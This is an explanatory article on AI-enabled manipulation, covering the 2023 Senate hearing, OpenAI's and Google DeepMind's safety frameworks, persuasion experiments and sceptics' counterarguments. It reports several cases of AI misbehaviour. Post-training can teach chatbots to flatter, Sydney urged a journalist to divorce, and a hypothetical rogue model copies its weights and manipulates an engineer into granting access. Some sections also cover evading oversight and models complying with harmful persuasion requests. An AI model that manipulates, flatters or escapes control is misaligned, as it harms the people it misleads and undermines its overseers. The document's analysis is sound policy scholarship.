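# AI-enabled manipulation of individuals: the policy debate and the evidence

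## What AI executives told the US Senate in 2023

AI-enabled manipulation is the use of artificial intelligence to change what a person believes or does by bypassing or corrupting their reasoning. Examples would include a chatbot that wears down a voter with invented facts and a shopping assistant that steers customers towards a hidden sponsor. Researchers, companies and legislators disagree about how serious the danger is and where it comes from. Much of this disagreement was already visible on 16 May 2023, when a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee questioned three witnesses about AI. They were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer of IBM; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a long-standing critic of current AI methods. This was the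 first in a series of hearings that the subcommittee continued in July and September.

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri raised manipulation in a question about elections, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He had been reading a new paper from researchers at MIT and Google, who had adapted a language model to the news that a particular group consumes. The model could then predict how that group would answer survey questions. Hawley asked what would happen when companies, governments, campaigns or foreign actors used such predictions to tune their strategies and draw a chosen response from voters.

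The paper, as Hawley described it, was about forecasting what groups think. Hawley supposed that a message built on such a forecast would also change people's minds, which is a separate matter, and Altman agreed without citing evidence. Altman called this "one of my areas of greatest concern". He was also worried about "the more general ability of these models to manipulate, to persuade", and to supply "one-on-one" interactive disinformation. He noted that an election was due the following year and that the models were improving.

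His answer also departed from how his company usually described the problem. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) treated disinformation as something that must be distributed as well as written to do much harm. He made the same argument to Senator Amy Klobuchar, who had got ChatGPT to draft a tweet sending voters to a made-up polling address. In *Transcript*, the rush transcript Hendrix (2023) prepared for Tech Policy Press, Altman replied that ChatGPT is a "single player experience" whose output still has to spread through social media or other channels, and that OpenAI can detect someone generating such tweets in bulk. That is a reasonable defence against mass propaganda, but it does little about a persuasive private conversation, which doesn't need social media to reach its audience and looks like ordinary use from the outside.

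### Remedies, and a threshold for licensing

Altman offered Hawley three remedies: voluntary company policies, some regulation, and public education. He said people should know when they are talking to an AI and when content might be machine-made, and there should be rules on what a company must disclose if its model has abilities of this sort. He was fairly hopeful that people would adapt. He said Photoshopped images had fooled people for a while before the public learned that an image might be doctored, and that AI would be "like that, but on steroids". Earlier in the hearing he had told the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, that users are "more capable than we often give them credit for", though he worried that they would use their own judgement less as the models improved.

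The Photoshop comparison partly holds, because people who know that a picture can be fake have a reason to doubt it. It works less well for arguments, because a reader who knows that a machine wrote an argument still doesn't know whether it is sound or what the machine's owner wants the reader to do. Altman partly conceded this when he said that education alone would not be enough because AI is interactive and can model and predict people.

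IBM also called for disclosure. "No person anywhere should be tricked into interacting with an AI system," Montgomery told the senators, and consumers should be able to reach a real person if they want one. She told Senator Chris Coons, in the exchange that Hendrix transcribed, that any algorithm used in elections should also come with disclosure of its data and performance. IBM wanted the law to govern particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether a new agency should license these tools, Altman was enthusiastic, while Montgomery preferred to build on existing regulators and would accept licences only for some systems.

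Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on how to decide which models a licensing regime would cover. Altman said the easy rule would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but he preferred capability thresholds, levels of ability at which extra requirements begin. When Ossoff asked which abilities, Altman would rather have followed up in writing, but "in the spirit of just opining" he named two. He said a model that can "persuade, manipulate, influence a person's behavior or a person's beliefs" would be "a good threshold", and a model that could help create new biological agents would be "a great threshold".

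Altman improvised this answer, and it would be unfair to read it as draft legislation. But it listed persuasion alongside biological weapons as a ground for government licensing, and its wording shows how hard the idea is to define, since almost any text can influence somebody's beliefs. Marcus had already told the senators about a then-unpublished study in which opinionated writing assistants shifted their users' views, so the models of 2023 arguably met the test as Altman phrased it. Yet Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono in the same hearing that licensing was for much more powerful future systems, not for what models could do that day. When Senator John Kennedy asked for concrete reforms, Altman suggested testing for dangerous capabilities and gave the example of a model that could copy itself and escape into the wild, without mentioning persuasion.

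The wording also fails to distinguish between persuasion, manipulation and deception. Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them, without force. It includes rational persuasion, which uses reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject, as when a doctor explains trial results and answers a patient's questions. Manipulation bypasses that examination, often through deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief. But a manipulator can also use true statements, for instance to play on guilt or fear. A licensing threshold that treated all of these alike would also cover an AI system that persuades people the way the doctor does.

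### Advertising, attention and influence that nobody notices

Hawley's other worry was commercial. He imagined a system that learns exactly what grips each person from the personal data large platforms hold, then uses this to hold their attention and draw out responses. Altman agreed that this was a concern and said other companies were already using AI to predict which advertisements a user would like. He said OpenAI was different because it didn't have "an ad-based business model", was not building profiles of its users for that purpose, and was not trying to get them to use the product more. "We'd love it if they'd use it less," he added, because the company was short of the chips it needed to run its models.

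Altman repeated to Ossoff that OpenAI tried not to design for maximum engagement. But a shortage of chips is only a temporary reason for restraint, and Altman left open the possibility of advertising. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever run advertisements, he said "I wouldn't say never", though he preferred subscriptions. The company has since brought advertising into ChatGPT. His testimony is best read as a description of OpenAI's incentives in May 2023. Marcus was sceptical at the time, expecting highly targeted advertising to arrive whatever OpenAI did and pointing out that the company had come to depend heavily on Microsoft.

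Marcus's main contribution was to warn that AI systems might "directly, maybe not even intentionally, manipulate people". He thought this was a worse risk than the one Hawley had pictured, in which somebody studies voters and then plans a campaign. A model reflects its training data, so a slant in the data could produce slanted answers on politics, health or anything else. Marcus called this "subtle manipulation", of which people may not be aware. Outsiders did not know what data had been used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. He called for transparency about training data and for independent scientists to be able to study the systems' political influence.

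If Marcus is right that people can be influenced without knowing it, users' complaints would undercount the problem, and so would surveys that ask people whether a chatbot has influenced them. Researchers would have to compare the beliefs of people who have used a system with those of similar people who haven't.

The relevant parts of the July hearing dealt more with false information than with manipulation in conversation. In a second *Transcript* by Hendrix (2023), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lists misinformation among the short-term risks in his opening statement, along with bias and privacy. He spent most of his time on biology. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months to study whether AI could help people misuse biology, and Amodei reported that existing tools could fill in some steps of weapons production, though incompletely and unreliably.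 *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, published by Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, reports that he asked the witnesses about threats to elections such as the spread of misinformation. Altman had proposed thresholds for both biology and persuasion in May, but he had offered only a concern about persuasion, while Anthropic brought the Senate a study and a forecast on biology.

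### Three routes to manipulation

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, learns from a great quantity of text and answers in written language. In his written testimony, Altman compares it to the auto-complete function on a phone, on a much larger scale. Given a request, the model predicts a likely next word, then the word after that, until the reply is complete.

The next stage is post-training, which is further training that shapes how the model behaves in conversation after it has learned from text. In 2023, OpenAI did this mainly by having people give feedback on the model's responses and training it towards the kind they favoured. Finally, the operator (the business running the chatbot) gives the model a set of instructions, called the system prompt, before the conversation starts. A bank might tell it to discuss only bank accounts and to stay polite. The user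 usually doesn't see these instructions, and the same model can behave quite differently under another set.

Manipulation can enter this process at different points. The most familiar route is misuse by an outsider, such as a fraudster who asks the model for a message that will frighten a pensioner into sending money, or a foreign agency that uses it to talk to thousands of voters. In these cases the developer's interests broadly align with the victim's, and the developer can train the model to refuse, watch for suspicious use and close accounts.

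The company that runs an assistant could also give it a hidden aim. A system prompt might instruct a customer-service bot to talk people out of refunds while sounding sympathetic, or post-training might build in a preference for the company's own products. Altman and Montgomery both favoured telling customers that they are talking to an AI, but this would do little to solve the problem, because customers would still not know whose interests the assistant was set up to serve. Altman came closer to addressing it when he told Ossoff that there should be requirements on how companies set these systems' values and how the systems answer questions "that can cause influence".

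The remaining route requires no ill intent. If people give higher ratings to replies that flatter or agree with them, post-training can teach a model to flatter and agree, even though no one asked for that. Other unwanted behaviour can also appear without the developers planning it. Marcus told Booker about Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft released in early 2023, which recommended that the journalist Kevin Roose get a divorce. Microsoft presumably did not instruct it to do so, though Marcus did not suggest that Roose was persuaded.

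That last detail illustrates a distinction that much of the later research depends on, between a model's propensity (how often it uses manipulative tactics) and its efficacy (how far its influence changes people's beliefs or behaviour). Sydney is evidence about propensity. A chatbot could flatter constantly and influence nobody, or rarely use manipulative tactics but be very effective when it did.

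### How researchers measure influence

Measuring efficacy requires an experiment. Suppose researchers randomly assign several hundred people to two groups. One group talks to a chatbot that argues for a new tax, and the other, the control group, talks to it about something unrelated. Everyone then rates their support for the tax from 0 to 100. If the control group averages 50 and the group that heard the argument averages 58, the chatbot's estimated effect is 8 points. Because the assignment was random, the groups should have been alike beforehand, apart from random variation, so the conversation is the likely cause of the difference.

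An 8-point effect could mean that everyone moved up by 8 points, or that a few people moved a long way while most stayed put, so it should not be read as 8 per cent of people changing their minds. Good evidence and a clever lie can both produce a shift from 50 to 58. This kind of experiment therefore measures persuasion, and researchers would have to examine the conversations separately to find out whether the chatbot manipulated anyone.

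Some studies count people who switch sides and report an odds ratio. Say 30 of 100 treated people switch, against 20 of 100 in the control group. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not:

- treated group: 30 ÷ 70, or about 0.43
- control group: 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25
- odds ratio: 0.43 ÷ 0.25, or about 1.7

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. If 30 per cent of people switch, against 20 per cent in the control group, the odds ratio is about 1.7, but the share who switched is 50 per cent higher, not 70 per cent, and the gap is 10 percentage points. The ratio can also make a tiny effect look large. If 17 people in 10,000 switch, against 10 in 10,000 in the control group, the odds ratio is again about 1.7, but the gap is only 7 people in 10,000. Readers need the underlying counts to judge the size of an effect.

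Setting Altman's threshold would require figures like these. It would also require deciding how large a shift is too large, and whether to compare the AI's message with no message at all or with a capable human persuader. Since 2023 the debate has settled into three positions. The first is that persuasive ability is itself a dangerous capability, which developers should measure and restrain before it grows further. The second is that the danger is overstated, because people are hard to move and a more fluent message seldom changes much. The third is that AI products themselves manipulate people, through the way companies design, train and profit from them.

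## The case that persuasive ability is a dangerous capability

People who hold this view do not need to show that chatbots already control anybody. Their claim is about what a more capable model would make possible. It can be set out as a numbered argument:

1. A model can hold a persuasive conversation at almost no cost, so whoever runs it can hold millions of them.
2. It can adapt each conversation to the person taking part.
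3. Its skill may rise as models become more capable in general, and the rise need not stop at the level of a good human persuader.
4. The people it influences may not notice.
5. So a capable enough model could change what very many people believe and do, with little chance that they would detect or correct it. Developers should therefore measure this ability and restrain it before it gets that far.

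### Cost, adaptation, skill and concealment

A campaign that wanted to talk with each of 100,000 undecided voters for fifteen minutes would need 25,000 hours of conversation, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one canvasser. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) bases its account of the danger on this need for labour. OpenAI argued that strong persuasion is rare because it takes effort of the kind that goes into a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, whereas a model could make anything up to its own level of skill "nearly zero-cost to generate". By this reasoning, even a mediocre AI persuader is a worry, because if it moved one voter in a hundred, the campaign would gain 1,000 votes for very little money. But the campaign would still have to get 100,000 people to start talking to the chatbot and keep going for fifteen minutes, and generating text cheaply does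 not solve that problem.

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can ask questions and personalise its message, which means fitting it to data about the person who receives it. For example, a fraudster's chatbot selling a fake investment to a retired teacher might learn from her answers that she can live with a low return but is afraid of having her money locked away. It could then drop the subject of returns and promise that she can withdraw whenever she likes. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, worry about the same technique being used on a larger scale, by terrorist groups to radicalise vulnerable people and by political actors to target hundreds of thousands of social media users.

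The most important claim in this case is that models are becoming more persuasive. Persuasion draws on abilities that developers are improving anyway, such as recalling evidence, working out the reason behind an objection and planning several steps ahead. A good doctor talking to a parent with doubts about a vaccine knows the main trials but has only ten minutes. A model could answer every follow-up question about every ingredient, at any hour and for as long as the parent wanted. A model instructed to talk the parent out of vaccinating could use the same abilities. A company could also train a model on the outcomes of more conversations than any salesperson has in a lifetime.

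Later in 2023 Altman went further than he had in the Senate. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* quotes his prediction that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", which might lead to "some very strange outcomes". If he was right, a safety regime triggered only by superhuman general ability would act too late, and persuasion needs its own test. But there is reason to doubt this forecast. Unlike chess, where the rules decide who wins, persuasion depends on a listener who can distrust the persuader, get bored or close the window, so the audience may limit how persuasive an AI can be.

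Concealment makes persuasion more dangerous because people can only learn to discount an influence that they sometimes notice. Suppose someone asks an assistant to compare five pension funds, and the assistant always lists the same fund first and describes the drawbacks of the other four in slightly more detail. Every sentence is true, and the customer chooses the favoured fund, believes the choice was entirely their own and has no reason to complain. When Altman compared AI to Photoshop, he was counting on people learning to discount its influence, which this customer has no chance to do. Marcus raised the same worry in the Senate. OpenAI's 2023 framework does not use this argument and relies on cost and strength alone.

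In all these cases a person or company is behind the influence, but some developers also worry about a model that manipulates people for its own ends. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives the example of a rogue AI that copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company's control, and lists hacking and manipulating humans as abilities it would need. A political campaign needs a small effect on many people, but a model trying to escape might only need one engineer to grant one permission. An experiment that reports an average shift across several hundred volunteers would therefore be a poor guide to that danger.

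### OpenAI's four levels

AI developers brought this view into company policy through safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's first framework, dated 18 December 2023, gave persuasion its own scale and tracked it alongside three other categories: cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

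| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | What OpenAI expected to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Negligible impact, since such articles are already common |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Significant help to biased journalism, voter-turnout campaigns and typical scams |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Possibly dramatic effects on elections |
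| Critical | Enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI would release a model only if it scored Medium or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing one only if it scored High or below. On paper, OpenAI would therefore have had to stop developing a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest, unless safeguards lowered its score.

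This proposal was more careful than the threshold Altman had improvised for Senator Ossoff, which almost any model would have met. Under OpenAI's scale, only extraordinary persuasiveness was cause for alarm. But the upper half of the scale was very hard to test. OpenAI did not define a "country-wide change agent", and it described its estimates of the levels as speculative. Like Altman's threshold, the scale measured how persuasive a model was, not the methods it used, although OpenAI did put its tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or secrets) in the same category.

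### Why OpenAI dropped the category

The second version came out on 15 April 2025 and no longer tracked persuasion. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an ability qualifies for tracking only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
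- **Severe:** a plausible scenario ends in severe harm, which OpenAI sets at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those actors using the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure exists to remedy it.

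OpenAI said it dropped the persuasion category because persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criteria they failed. It added that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and pointed to its work on marking where AI-generated content comes from. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists the measures that would replace the category: the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations (coordinated and usually concealed campaigns to sway public opinion).

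Persuasion probably fell short on severity or speed rather than novelty. Propaganda is old, but the novelty criterion mentions cost and scale, and near-zero cost was OpenAI's entire argument in 2023. A stolen election would be a disaster, but its harm is hard to count in deaths or dollars, and opinions usually change slowly enough for other people to respond. Severity can't explain the change by itself, though, because the 2023 framework already defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or severe harm to many people, and it still tracked persuasion.

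The decision drew criticism. Shyam Krishna told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI "appears to be shifting its approach". Fortune also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who welcomed the update overall but had a different complaint, that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular purpose). *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the sharpest attack on the treatment of persuasion. It argues that OpenAI left persuasion out because the company sees the risks as "mundane and reversible", and predicts that they will not stay that way.

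The essay is guessing at OpenAI's motives, but it identifies a real gap. The 2025 framework has a second list, called Research Categories, for abilities that fail the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks there, and could have done the same with persuasion. It said it would keep studying its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", but it didn't commit to developing threat models and rigorous tests, as it does for abilities on the list. The only remnant of the old category is under long-range autonomy, where OpenAI includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed" among the things a self-directed model might carry out.

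### Google DeepMind and the EU add it

Five months later Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, made the opposite decision. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. The company uses this term for a capability threshold at which a model, without extra safeguards, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches this one if somebody could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions, reasonably resulting in additional harm "at severe scale".

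Google's definition covers a model's effect on people over a series of exchanges, whereas OpenAI's 2023 scale compared a model's output with articles and human persuaders. Google's definition also requires harm, so a model that changed many people's beliefs without harming anyone would not meet it. Google does not say how large a "substantial" change is or how many people "severe scale" involves.

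In April 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* introduced Tracked Capability Levels to catch significant risks below the severe threshold. There are two, one for CBRN weapons and one for a model's ability to understand its situation and get around basic oversight. Google left room to add more, but manipulation still has only a single threshold, which Google labels "exploratory", and no lower level at which milder harm would trigger a formal response.

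For models that reach the manipulation threshold, Google recommends protecting the weights to a moderate standard, the same as for cyberattack and CBRN. It advises against more burdensome measures because it expects the harm to unfold slowly and society to be able to defend itself. Much the same considerations would make persuasion fail OpenAI's fifth criterion. The two companies may not disagree much about the danger itself, but Google treats slow and partly reversible harm as a reason for lighter precautions, while under OpenAI's criteria it is a reason to leave persuasion off the list.

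The European Union has since made it harder for a developer to leave manipulation out altogether. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies with the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. The Code treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. The Act separately bans certain manipulative practices. OpenAI contributed to the Code and endorsed it, according to the company's *Advancing Responsible AI Across Europe*.

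Legal requirements thus led OpenAI to cover manipulation again. On 28 May 2026 the company published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets the European Code and a Californian statute on frontier AI. OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The new framework defines harmful manipulation as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

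The document has a heading for a manipulation risk tier but little under it. Cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control each get three tiers, with descriptions and examples. For manipulation, OpenAI gives no tiers and no test, and calls its approach "exploratory". It estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks, but not yet for manipulation. The document sets the threshold for serious harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, far lower than the threshold in the Preparedness Framework. Even the lower threshold fits manipulation badly, because a campaign that slightly misleads a million people may never produce a recognisable incident.

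### Whether anyone can test for it before release

OpenAI explains the missing test by saying that many manipulation risks are "best addressed through system level mitigations", such as monitoring after release, rather than by evaluating models beforehand. It says little more, but one could argue that any threshold fixed before release is a guess because persuasion is hard to test. In biology, a tester can ask a model how to fix a failed laboratory step and check the reply against what experts know. Persuasion has no correct answer to check against, because the result depends on who is listening, what they stand to lose and how long the conversation lasts. A twenty-minute test with paid volunteers may reveal little about the effect on a lonely user after six months. Testers cannot ethically find out whether a model could talk people out of their life savings, and no laboratory can hire a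 country-wide change agent for comparison.

Google DeepMind has responded by building the tests anyway. When it announced its threshold, the company told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that it had developed a new suite of evaluations with human participants. Google DeepMind (2026), reporting on the experiments that followed, calls these evaluations the foundation of how it tests its models for harmful manipulation and says it will keep refining them. The evaluations measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and what people then believe and do, in more than one country and on several high-stakes subjects.

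A persuasion test can be useful without predicting how much harm a model would cause, because it can show whether a new model persuades people more than the last one did. Google's framework uses early-warning evaluations and alert thresholds to prompt a closer look before a model reaches the critical level. OpenAI accepts imperfect tests for other dangers. Its governance framework relies on evaluations that measure "proxies" for those dangers, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of them can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't prove that it has.

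Monitoring suits the coordinated campaigns in OpenAI's definition but, like the bulk detection Altman described to the Senate, does little about manipulation in private conversations. If the weights leak or the developer publishes them, the developer can no longer monitor how the model is used. The objection is strong against anyone who claims to know the exact level at which persuasion becomes catastrophic. It is a much weaker reason not to test, and a company can test before release and monitor afterwards.

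The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a team member at the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the new tracked levels but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement. The reviewer notes that Google may involve external experts "as needed" but does not commit to when, how or with what information. The lack of a commitment to outside scrutiny matters more for manipulation than for most risks, because so much depends on how the company interprets words like "substantially".

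### What the companies publish in late 2026

Both approaches remain in use. In September 2026, an OpenAI help page presented both the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework as current policy. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page listed version 3.1 as the latest in July, and the company's October model report still follows its system of critical and tracked levels.

Google's model reports now routinely cover manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes it among four risk domains. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about fifteen pages to it, more than to either CBRN or cybersecurity, and includes an assessment against the critical level and a section on independent external testing. But the report's chapter on safeguards against misuse has parts on cyberattack and CBRN and none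 on manipulation. OpenAI also promises a report for each model that its governance framework covers, but it has not set levels for manipulation, so it has no threshold to report against.

A capability test does not show whether a model will comply with a request to help manipulate someone. In February 2026, Kowal and colleagues published a test of how readily recent models attempt persuasion on harmful subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models complied with almost none of the extreme requests. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had already put through its manipulation evaluations, complied with almost every persuasion request in the test, and the researchers did not have to bypass its safeguards.

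## The case that the danger is overstated

Even if an AI model complies with every request for propaganda, the propaganda works only if people read it and believe it. Sceptics think both are much harder to achieve than the case for alarm assumes. Their argument took shape in 2023 in *Misinformation reloaded?*, in which Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study news and misinformation, and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier called three common fears about generative AI overblown. The fears were that these systems, which produce text, images, audio or video, would make false content more plentiful, more convincing and better fitted to each reader. Simon and Altay made the case at greater length after the 2024 elections, as did the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan in separate work.

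Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, accept that language models are persuasive, though not necessarily more so than the best messages people already use. They doubt that this ability changes much outside experiments.

### Why people are hard to persuade

In his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) and an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Mercier argues that people are not gullible. He says they are good at working out whom to trust, and that mass persuasion by politicians, preachers or advertisers almost never changes public opinion much. People protect themselves through what he calls "open vigilance", checking a claim against what they already know, weighing the reasons for it, and considering whether the source is competent and means well. If a stranger posts that the police have arrested the mayor, a reader who saw the mayor at the market that morning will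 doubt it, and other readers may wonder why the local paper hasn't reported it.

Vigilant people still make mistakes, but Mercier thinks they more often reject good information than accept bad information. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis that pooled studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. On average, people were good at telling true news from false, and their typical error was to disbelieve true stories.

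Election campaigns provide the best evidence outside the laboratory. Simon and Altay report that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and found an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 online advertisements each over eight months, and turnout changed only slightly. Commercial advertising works only slightly better. Raising a brand's advertising budget by 1 per cent typically raises sales by about 0.1 per cent.

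These are strong results, but they come mostly from contests already crowded with messages. The 2024 election cycle in the United States cost more than $15 billion, and one more message about a presidential candidate adds little to what voters have already heard. A person who has never heard of a particular pension product has much less to check a claim against. Simon and Altay allow that AI-generated content could matter more where little other information circulates.

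### Cheap content and scarce attention

OpenAI argued in 2023 that AI would make persuasive content almost free to produce. Sceptics reply that production was never the main obstacle, because people have limited attention. False stories were already cheap and plentiful, and most went unnoticed. A campaign that generates a million more articles does not give people more time to read them.

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that, because people read so much more reliable content than false content, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news before misinformation gained more readings. Suppose that 2 of every 100 stories a person reads are false. If AI increased readings of both kinds of story by 10 per cent, reliable stories would gain 9.8 readings and false ones 0.2. False stories would need a boost 49 times as large to gain as many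 readings as reliable ones. But the calculation gives every reading equal weight, and one false story about a cancer treatment can do harm that many accurate stories on other subjects won't undo.

The sceptics also think that demand limits how far misinformation spreads. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, argue that people seek out stories that fit their view of the world, so false stories mostly reach readers who already agree with them. Those readers don't need a polished fake. Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated that the content in each deceptive use of AI in their collection would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI.

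Another possible reason so few political deepfakes are meant to deceive is that their creators fear the consequences. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers, political consultants and other creators make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote somebody, to limit legal and reputational risks. If so, an anonymous or foreign campaign with no reputation to lose may not hold back.

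The argument from demand is also weaker for fraud. Kapoor and Narayanan leave scams out of their analysis and accept that more sophisticated videos could make a scam more convincing. A fraudster doesn't need to shift public opinion. Even if 9,990 of the 10,000 pensioners a chatbot contacts see through it, the other ten may lose their savings. The sceptics' evidence that AI did not swing elections is therefore little help in estimating how many individuals it could harm.

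### Cambridge Analytica and earlier alarms

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that warnings of this kind have a poor record. In 1912 a bill against editing photographs of people without their consent died in the US Senate. In 2019 OpenAI held back the most capable versions of GPT-2, an early language model, partly because it feared that people would use them to produce misinformation. When Meta released its LLaMA model in 2023, news outlets predicted a deluge of misinformation, but Kapoor and Narayanan have seen no evidence of large-scale voter persuasion with it. This record is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but a weaker reason to dismiss the next one, since GPT-2 could barely keep up a coherent conversation.

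The closest precedent for personalised AI persuasion is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The firm obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz that only a few hundred thousand people took. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, boasted that the firm could predict the personality of every adult in the United States and tailor political messages to match. On gun rights, for example, an anxious voter might see an advertisement about burglary, while a voter who cared about tradition would see a father and son hunting. After newspapers exposed the data collection in March 2018, many people came to believe that the firm had helped decide Trump's election and the Brexit referendum.

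The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, investigated Cambridge Analytica for more than three years. In 2020 it reported that the firm had relied mainly on well-known methods and widely available software, and that some of its own staff had worried about their leaders' public claims. The regulator found no significant work by the firm on the Brexit referendum. The firm had misused personal data, but there was no evidence that it had a powerful new method of psychological manipulation.

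The sceptics also rely on research into microtargeting, the practice of sending different messages to narrow groups chosen from their personal data, because inspecting a company's files can't measure how its advertisements affected voters. Simon and Altay conclude that political targeting has small effects at best, which vary with the context, and that using more than a few facts about each person adds little. Campaigns seldom use even the targeting methods they have. They spend most of their targeted advertising money on audiences picked by a single criterion, such as gender, and party strategists often overrule their data models on gut feeling.

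Cambridge Analytica profited from a reputation for controlling minds, and Simon and Altay argue that parts of the AI industry similarly stand to benefit from claims that their products are powerful. Altman's warnings about superhuman persuasion could reflect this interest, though that would not make them false.

The comparison with Cambridge Analytica works less well for chatbots. Cambridge Analytica guessed at a person's character from old data and chose an advertisement, which was wasted if the guess was wrong. A chatbot can ask the person questions and change its argument in the next sentence if its first guess was wrong. Simon and Altay acknowledge that models can infer facts such as a person's occupation from that person's writing, but they doubt that such information would be complete and current enough to persuade people, or that political campaigns would obtain it. These doubts are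 reasonable for campaigns, but the company that runs the chatbot already has the conversation.

### Policy, and the harm that alarm can do

The sceptics still want some government oversight of AI companies. Simon and Altay favour monitoring and regulating harmful uses in elections, and Kapoor and Narayanan point out that existing law already covers some of these uses. The Federal Communications Commission fined a caller $6 million for using a cloned voice of President Joe Biden to discourage voting in New Hampshire, and it enforces its rules on such calls whether or not they involve AI. Online platforms also have long experience of removing networks of scammers.

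In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) generalise this into a policy of resilience: institutions should prepare to respond quickly to harms that nobody can predict, and focus on how people use AI rather than on how capable it is becoming. OpenAI took a similar approach when it dropped its persuasion category and chose to rely on usage rules and investigations. Like monitoring after release, resilience works less well for private conversations than for public incidents such as the fake Biden call.

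Broad new rules could also restrict lawful speech. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a Californian candidate who lost his voice to laryngitis and openly used an AI clone of it to read his typed messages aloud when he met voters. A general ban on synthetic voices in campaigns would have prevented this. *The AI Election Panic*, published by Tech Policy Press, warns against policy driven by fear and quotes Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, comparing deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb".

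Sceptics add that the alarm itself can do harm. If voters hear often enough that AI is corrupting elections, they may doubt an honest result or see no point in voting. Simon, Altay and Mercier also warn that people may lose trust in accurate news. The evidence for these harms is modest. In one American survey that Simon and Altay cite, four in five people were worried about AI and election misinformation. Those who followed more news about AI were more worried, but this may be because worried people read more about AI. Another study found that alarming coverage of misinformation lowered trust in news on social media but raised trust in print.

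The sceptics can't press this charge very hard without undermining their own position, because if media messages rarely change minds, alarming messages about AI should rarely change them either. Simon and Altay recognise this and expect the effect to be small. They also say that the warnings may have done some good and that overreacting may turn out to do less harm than underreacting, which is nearly all that many supporters of precaution would ask them to concede.

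### A conversation is not an advertisement

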